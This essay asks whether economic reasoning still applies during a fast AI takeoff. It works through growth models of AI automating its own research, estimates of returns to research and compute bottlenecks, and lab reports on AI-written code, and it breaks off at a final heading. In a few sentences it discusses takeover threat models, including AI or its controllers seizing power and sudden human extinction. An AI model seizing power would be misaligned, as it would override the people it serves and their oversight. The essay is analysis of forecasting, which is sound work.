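# Would a fast AI takeoff make economic reasoning inapplicable?

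## The question, and the economic and AI terms it turns on

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years. Economics is the study of how people produce, exchange and distribute goods, and governments and firms use it to predict how a new technology will affect jobs, incomes and prices. People disagree about whether economics would be useful during a fast takeoff.

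The strong claim, crudely put, is that economic reasoning would be no help at all. Suppose an AI system was a capable assistant in March and by June surpassed every human expert. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, lawsuits can take as long, and workers who lose one trade need time to learn another. Firms, courts and workers would still be adjusting to the March system when the June system arrived. Prices, wages and contracts would then reflect conditions that no longer held, and forecasts based on how these normally behave would be no guide to the danger.

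Economists reply that their subject is choice with limited means, and that an intelligent machine does not make means unlimited. They can add that people who model takeoffs use economic tools. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that several recent models of AI improving itself start from a theory of economic growth. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a takeoff to be sudden and fatal, meant the title of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) seriously, because he thought the problem looked more like existing economics than like anything in physics or computer science.

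The idea of a takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord points out that this step can repeat, with each system building a successor that is better at building successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines the explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

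### Four layers of economic reasoning

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "economics", which covers at least four kinds of reasoning: about choice under scarcity, about market equilibrium, about institutions such as property and wage labour, and about numbers that economists have estimated from past economies. Each kind rests on different assumptions, so a fast AI takeoff could make one inapplicable while the others still apply.

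In its most general sense, economic reasoning is about choice under scarcity. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the science that studies "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative ...". Susan Howson, in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, calls this still the most widely used definition, though some economists think that their statistical and mathematical methods now distinguish the discipline better than any subject matter does. A castaway who has enough daylight to fish or to mend the roof, but not both, has an economic problem in Robbins's sense, even without money, markets or landlords. Yudkowsky lists machine intelligences alongside individuals and firms among the agents that microeconomics studies, although Robbins's words "human behaviour" might seem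 to exclude them.

This layer would fail only if people could satisfy all their wants and still have means left over. Elon Musk apparently expects something close to that. He predicts that AI and robots will make so much that they will "run out of things to do for humans" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*).

Market equilibrium is a narrower idea: it is the state in which buyers want as much as sellers offer at the going price, so nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Much applied economics assumes that markets reach this state. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses a model of firms competing in equilibrium under supply and demand to explain how AI abilities can rise quickly while the economy changes little. Its explanation is that the economy depends on organisations, and current AI models are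 still fairly poor at coordinating. But markets need time to reach equilibrium. On the afternoon before a hurricane, a shop may sell out of bottled water at yesterday's price. Water is still scarce and the shop's property rights still hold, but the market is out of equilibrium because buyers want more water at that price than the shop has.

The institutional layer consists of the arrangements that most markets rely on: owners can keep what they own, courts enforce contracts, and most people earn their income from wages. Societies have done without some of these. Monasteries allocate work without wages, and prisoners of war have traded rations at prices set in cigarettes, with no court to enforce the trades. Property rights would fail if an AI system were strong enough to take what it wanted, or if a government were too weak to protect them, but resources would still be scarce in either case.

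The last layer consists of numbers, such as how fast output grows, what share of income goes to workers, and how readily firms replace people with machines. Economists estimate these from past data, and the equations can still hold when the estimates no longer do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes widely differing growth scenarios for AI. One draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates a modest boost to gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what an economy produces). Another draws on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and has growth reaching 30 percent a year or higher by the end of the decade. Both scenarios are compatible with everything Robbins wrote.

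The layers are partly linked. If nothing were scarce, prices would fall to zero and property would hardly matter, so markets would end too. But markets, courts and estimates could all fail while people or machines still had to choose how to use scarce resources.

### Inputs, costs and substitution

Arguments about takeoff rely heavily on a few terms from economics. A *production function* is a rule that gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs. The two standard inputs are *labour*, the work people do, and *capital*, the durable things they use to do it. In a bakery, the baker's work is labour and the oven is capital. Economists write the function as Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. AI blurs the distinction between capital and labour. A data centre is capital, but if its software does a clerk's job, in many models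 that work counts as labour.

The *opportunity cost* of using something is the value of the best alternative given up. For an evening spent painting the fence, it is what the painter would have earned or enjoyed by doing the next best thing. AI laboratories face opportunity costs too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long international limits on AI could hold, divides all computing capacity among serving customers, research into greater capability, and research into safety. The shares must add up to one, so a larger share for safety leaves less for customers or capability research.

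The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity for most cooks, left and right shoes an elasticity of zero. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a producer shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. A common production function with a fixed elasticity is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

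An economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, which together produce one unit of output. Labour then grows a hundredfold while capital stays fixed. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30, and adding more labour would keep raising it without limit. If σ is ½, output rises only to 1.98, and even infinite labour could not raise it above 2. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output and becomes a *bottleneck*, which is an input or task that nobody can expand quickly and that holds back the total.

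That arithmetic matters when the abundant input is cognitive labour. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which models how AI might automate first part and then all of cognitive labour, gives the example of building a house, which requires physical inputs that no amount of thought can replace. In Davidson's model, if capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive labour grows to infinity, GDP rises only about fourfold.

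### Measuring a takeoff

Some definitions measure takeoff speed by what AI can do, and others by its effect on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, gives a leading example of each.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or more, so a three-month takeoff would be moderate. Measuring takeoff this way requires defining its start and end points. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientific ability in every field, and assumes this takes 18 months with development at full speed. Davidson mostly uses the time from AI that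 could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards, since world output now takes roughly twenty years to double. The same test can be applied to any two periods if one is four times as long as the other. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied it to estimates of output since prehistory and found only two apparent cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, based on sparser records, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

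Davidson argues that a takeoff in AI capability can be faster or slower than the resulting takeoff in economic output. Regulation, safety concerns or a shortage of physical equipment might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, so that a fast takeoff in capability produced a slow one in output. Progress may also stay inside the laboratories for a time, and Sarma and colleagues observe that outsiders would then see little of it. But if employers adopt better systems more quickly than they adopted worse ones, output will change more abruptly than capability.

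*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI's small share of the economy can have the same effect through simple arithmetic. Suppose that AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of output stays constant. Total output grows by about 1 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third, and in the fourth it multiplies more than fivefold. There is no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff does not count as slow by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

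In an extreme case, a takeoff would end the human economy without a single unusual year in the output statistics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky as mainly expecting growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies.

### Effects of speed and effects of capability

The claim that a fast takeoff would make economic reasoning inapplicable often combines two worries. One is that change would come too quickly for people to adjust. The other is that AI would be able to replace or overpower people whenever it arrived. We can separate them by considering what would happen if the same machines arrived over fifty years instead of five months. Any problems that would disappear with the slower arrival are effects of speed, and the rest are effects of capability.

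Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the effect of speed by imagining the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, events would take the same course, only faster. But people do not think or learn faster when technology speeds up, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. The essay compares this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The technology is the same as in the real century, so the added danger comes entirely from the pace.

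A prediction of unemployment from robots can be an argument from capability. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, written three years before the paper on ultraintelligent machines, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to design efficient low-grade robots that would take people's jobs. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but his argument depends on what the robots can do and what they cost, not on the date. Musk's prediction about money is also an argument from capability, since it rests on abundance and would be no more or less true if that abundance took a century to build.

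Many harms depend on both how fast AI advances and how capable it becomes. If AI takes over half of all occupations, a displaced worker may manage to move into the other half in ten years but probably not in ten weeks, so the harm comes largely from speed. If AI does every job better and more cheaply, extra time to retrain helps little. AI, or whoever controls it, could seize power only if the AI were capable enough. But Davidson argues that speed would also matter, because a faster takeoff leaves less time for warning signs to appear and for people to act on them, and makes it more likely that one group gets decisively ahead.

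Whether a takeoff is fast depends on what has to keep up with it. A trader can change a price in seconds, but a power station takes years to build, so the same takeoff might leave traders enough time to adjust and builders too little. In one scenario in Yudkowsky's paper, roughly the economist Robin Hanson's view, the world economy comes to double every month to every year. That is extremely fast by historical standards, yet in the scenario it is gradual enough to give people some chance to react. A fast takeoff is also not necessarily a surprising one. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, separates how quickly capabilities improve from whether they improve smoothly or in jumps. If people had foreseen the path of a fast takeoff, they could at least write contracts and pass laws in advance, while a sudden jump during a slow takeoff might find them unprepared.

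## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. For example, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might run copies of its best system as researchers. If the copies find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many of them on the same chips, all looking for the next saving. If they take less time to find that saving than the first, the one after it may take even less.

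A loop like this need not lead to an explosion. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet chips improved at a fairly predictable pace for decades. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a feedback loop, which most technologies arguably have, from a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. I. J. Good thought such a loop would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, a relationship economists had put into an equation long before AI could do research.

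### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which new technology comes from research and each advance makes the next one harder. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. For AI, A is software efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing needed for the same work. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

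The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment, and the second result adds almost nothing. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 50 percent faster.

The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI. Researchers have removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and they can make each gain only once. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each time software efficiency doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter.

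With a fixed number of researchers, growth keeps slowing down. Steady growth requires more and more researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this has been true in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Jones suggested that better technology had allowed the population to grow, which supplied the extra researchers. Two years earlier, the economist Michael Kremer had modelled a million years of history in a similar way. According to Ord, Kremer found that growth rates had been roughly proportional to the population at the time.

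AI makes the link from technology to researchers much tighter, because a laboratory can copy software far faster than people can raise and train children. If AI does all the research, the workforce is simply computing power multiplied by software efficiency: L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

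The new exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. A doubling of software efficiency now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also leaves only harder ideas to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1.

That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Some papers, including Ord's, use r for the exponent p instead.) r and p pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5.

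A one-time purchase of chips that doubles C speeds up research by the same factor at every level of A. But it doesn't change p, so it can't turn a loop that fizzles out into one that accelerates.

### A worked example

Suppose that a laboratory hands all its research to AI at a time when software efficiency is growing sixfold a year, and that the AI researchers at first work at the pace of the people they replace. Sixfold growth a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate, g, of about 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. When p is above 1, the equation implies that 1/g falls by p − 1 every year. It starts at about 0.56, and growth becomes infinitely fast when it reaches zero. The time this takes, in years, is

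1/((p − 1)g)

or about 1.1 years if p is 1.5 and 2.8 years if p is 1.2.

With p at 1.5, the first doubling of efficiency takes about four months, the next takes less than three, and the one after that takes about two. After a year, the software is about ninety times as efficient as it was at the start, compared with six times at the old pace. With p at 1.2, the acceleration is harder to notice. Efficiency rises about ninefold in the first year, which an observer might attribute to an unusually good year, and about sixtyfold in the second. If p were 0.8, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last, so there would be no explosion.

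The times depend on the starting pace as much as on p. Tadepalli pools several estimates of past efficiency growth, which differ by an order of magnitude, to get a rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that starting rate, the times double to roughly 2.2 and 5.4 years. But the AI workforce might be much larger than the human one from the first day. If automation immediately multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred, then with λ at 0.6 progress would become sixteen times faster, and the 2.8 years would shrink to about nine weeks.

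Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects a literal infinity. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run short of food. Equations for an intelligence explosion may likewise fit for a while and then fail, perhaps because software has reached the limits of current chips, neural networks or the available training data. These limits could lie far below the highest intelligence possible in principle. But a higher limit would prolong the growth only slightly. With p at 1.5, growth would stop after about a year if the limit were a hundred times the starting efficiency, and only five weeks later if it were ten thousand times.

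Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the system's accuracy on a certain kind of task reaches 100 percent.

### How long one round of the loop takes

If the speed of progress depends on A raised to a fixed power, any lasting acceleration makes A infinite at some date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt equals A × log A, for instance, the percentage growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date. Such an equation might hold if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues to learn from. Ord considers this a fairly narrow possibility as long as improvements feed back into research instantly.

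Researchers must design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time one round of this takes the *generation time*. If every round takes three months, there are four rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency is still finite at the end of the year. It could become infinite in a limited time only if infinitely many rounds took place in that time.

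In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Progress becomes infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord proves that when the rounds do shrink quickly enough, progress becomes infinite in a finite time even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

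Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software around the model that organises its work, in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that when much research is under way, the length of the development cycle limits how strongly the loop can amplify progress. Ord therefore suggests that growth might first speed up as machines take over from people, then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate once generations cannot get any shorter, and finally level off at some ceiling.

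Whether the growth curve would reach infinity in a finite time matters little to institutions that have to keep up. As Ord notes, AI that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. The distinction matters more to forecasters, because they cannot predict the curve's future course from a short stretch of data. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, its growth would look explosive, but continuing in the same steps would never make it infinite in a finite time. A feedback loop may also start or stop accelerating later.

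### Limits on running research in parallel

The nine-week figure depends on a hundred times as many researchers making progress sixteen times as fast. In Jones's equation, any speed is possible with enough researchers, because λ stays the same no matter how many there are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers to the staff would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and much of this has to happen in order.

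AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once but cannot finish any single one sooner. Coordination also limits research, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can split up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible *parallelization technology*, and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents as an example. In Trammell's model, either the number of researchers or the state of this technology limits research, whichever is scarcer.

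The outcome after automation then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing workforce, r above 1 is still enough for an explosion. If it falls behind the workforce but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

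Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts of when it will happen, because they rest on past returns to research and leave out how much more progress a larger group of researchers would make in the same time. Researchers have barely studied this, but they could measure it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far each group gets before a fixed deadline.

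Some features of AI would make parallel research easier than it is for people. Copies can start with identical knowledge and share their code and records without years of education, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time gain. AI researchers will presumably not leave to found a rival company, and each may develop better judgement about which experiments to try. But copies of one model currently tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

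### More copies and better copies

Setting L equal to C × A also implies that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli points out the awkward consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model avoids this by treating research as a large set of tasks. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much it gets done per unit of compute on the tasks within its reach. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, research output can never exceed what the human researchers could produce alone, multiplied by

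(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited copies. If it can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is roughly 370-fold.

Improving efficiency alone therefore runs into this limit. If only capability improves, the laboratory can use AI for more tasks, but it has to spread the same computing over all of them, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the pace. In the model, each has its own returns to research effort, and both values must be above 1.

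Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate uses data on the *time horizon* of AI from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli uses the growth of this horizon and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to calculate that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human research work each time the horizon doubles. This assumes that the lengths of long tasks are distributed in real research much as they are in the tests.

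Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it, and the uncertainty is wide. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and 49 percent of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges depend on which published estimates were chosen and much of the data is poor. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. If the model is right, the most useful thing to know is how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

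The model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. It also gives little weight to AI that surpasses the best people. An AI system with superhuman judgement about research directions would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

All the calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and models an economy with several sectors, each with its own research. Progress in one sector can help research in another. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who can work on both software and chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. They also model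 an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and people spend part of the extra output on more chips and research.

Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, explain how to measure the strength of such loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose a one percent gain in software efficiency directly speeds up further gains by 0.5 percent. It also makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and each percent of capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent, which adds 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The total is 0.9, so growth slows down. If AI became more useful in research, so that each percent of capability sped it up by 0.7 percent, the total would be 1.06 and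 growth would accelerate. With fully automated research and fixed chips, this total is the exponent p.

Davidson and colleagues derive a similar condition for the whole economy. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that all software research is automated but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Within six years, simulated output reaches a singularity, the point where the equations give an infinite value.

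*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that if automation advanced equally in every sector, including research, AI would need to do only 13 percent of tasks to cause explosive growth. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

The threshold is low in large part because Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, which means that tasks left to people can never limit total output. With an elasticity below 1, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less, and growth would tail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. The six-year simulation also leaves out these bottlenecks. An economy only slightly above the 13 percent threshold might take many decades to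 reach the singularity, so the threshold doesn't show when growth would become dramatic. Physical limits, such as the time needed to build chip factories, could slow growth further.

Feedback loops can also run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when laboratories learn from each other's improvements, AI progress can become self-amplifying across the industry even though no single laboratory's loop is strong enough to make it so alone.

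### What growth theory contributes and what it leaves out

Economists built these models or the earlier ones they come from. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a growth equation to examine Good's argument. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists a series of works on AI and growth that use semi-endogenous growth theory, the approach Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff from such a model is relying on economics, and so cannot consistently claim that economics doesn't apply to takeoffs.

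But the models draw on only part of economics. Jones's equation relates the inputs of research to its results. When the researchers are copies of an AI system on a fixed stock of chips, the equation contains no prices, wages, owners or courts, so it could remain accurate even if all of these stopped working. Economists also estimate λ and β from the work of human researchers, whose numbers grew over years or decades, and the values may be different for a million copies of one AI system.

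It is also unclear what an explosion in these models would mean for what AI could do. Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, in which case the models probably understate the possible speed. Cunningham and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI becomes very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at the wide range of work the economy needs.

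The models mostly represent human decisions as fixed numbers. For instance, the software models hold C, the compute devoted to research, constant. In practice, managers decide how to divide compute between research and paying customers. If the returns to research rose sharply, they would have good reason to move chips from serving customers to research, and the takeoff would go faster than in a model with fixed C. A government that wanted to slow the takeoff could try to make them move chips out of research.

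## The evidence on how fast a takeoff would be

AI does not yet do all the research that improves AI, so nobody can measure r for AI researchers directly. Economists estimate it from what human researchers have achieved. If research effort in a field steadily doubles every two years and software efficiency steadily doubles every year, each doubling of effort brings two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2.

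Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made such estimates for three branches of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in each branch and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives their central values of r as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two branches, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so they are consistent with either an explosion or a loop that slows down and stops.

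Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these numbers. Language models rely on some ideas that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses part of the effort behind them. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency and had to assume it was constant. As an alternative to counting papers, they used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. By their central figures, research inputs grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year and software efficiency at 1.1, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

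Another problem is that laboratories were adding chips quickly throughout the period. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute and much smaller ones when there is little. Some of the gains credited to research may therefore come from the added chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements that laboratories make after the main training run, and counting those would raise r.

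*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also calculates how fast progress would be under the central values once AI does all the research. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The calculation starts with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks.

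The λ estimate of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated effort should keep the gain below twofold. The growing supply of chips may explain the excess. If λ is lower and β is reduced in proportion, so that r stays the same, progress takes longer to become ten times as fast: about 23 months if λ is 1, and about three years if λ is 0.6. Even a precise estimate of r would therefore leave the speed of a takeoff uncertain.

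### Whether research needs more chips

The paper considers four frictions: diminishing returns, a shortage of compute for experiments, tasks that AI cannot take over, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are. The compute shortage is the only one anyone has tried to measure directly, and the result depends on what counts as an experiment.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that can easily substitute one for the other will respond by buying much more compute per researcher, and these laboratories did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58. If that is right, an abundance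 of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

But perhaps researchers can learn how to improve the largest models only from experiments of nearly the same size. Progress would then depend on how many such experiments a laboratory can afford. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. If the true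 value is zero, adding a million AI researchers without more experiments would achieve almost nothing. More efficient software would not help either, because it makes experiments and frontier training runs cheaper by the same proportion, and laboratories use the savings to train larger models, which require larger experiments.

Neither estimate is well supported. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report for how much compute goes to research. It put research compute at a third of training compute at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Settling the matter would take experiments, and Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover,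 or testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

A shortage of compute could also stop an explosion without preventing a fast takeoff. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson takes a formula that economists use to argue for the bottleneck, with an elasticity of about 0.83, and supposes an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Software progress then reaches a maximum of about 30 times its old pace, so a year's worth would take 12 days. Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of exactly 1, with compute contributing two-thirds of research. The speed then has no upper limit, but extra researchers count for only a third as much. That reduces their central values of r to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would slow down.

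The evidence on the other two frictions is thinner. Nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Laboratories can keep improving a model after that, or find ways to train the next one faster, but it isn't clear how far either approach can go. Training data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. But in mathematics and coding, models now generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since a program can test many changes quickly, but biology often requires slow and costly experiments.

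### What the laboratories report

The most direct evidence comes from companies that already use AI for research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track figures like this, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how labs divide their compute.

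Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May the company's model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that engineers added to the main codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In one recurring test, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run faster. Its average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

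Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the earlier part of the session, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

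*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, and outside tests as evidence that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The paper also notes that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could finish.

In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in capabilities more than greater training compute has, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models. The first claim makes a takeoff through software alone more plausible. If outsiders overestimated compute by more for recent models than for earlier ones, they have also underestimated how fast software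 was improving. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that experiments are a bottleneck.

### From automated work to faster progress

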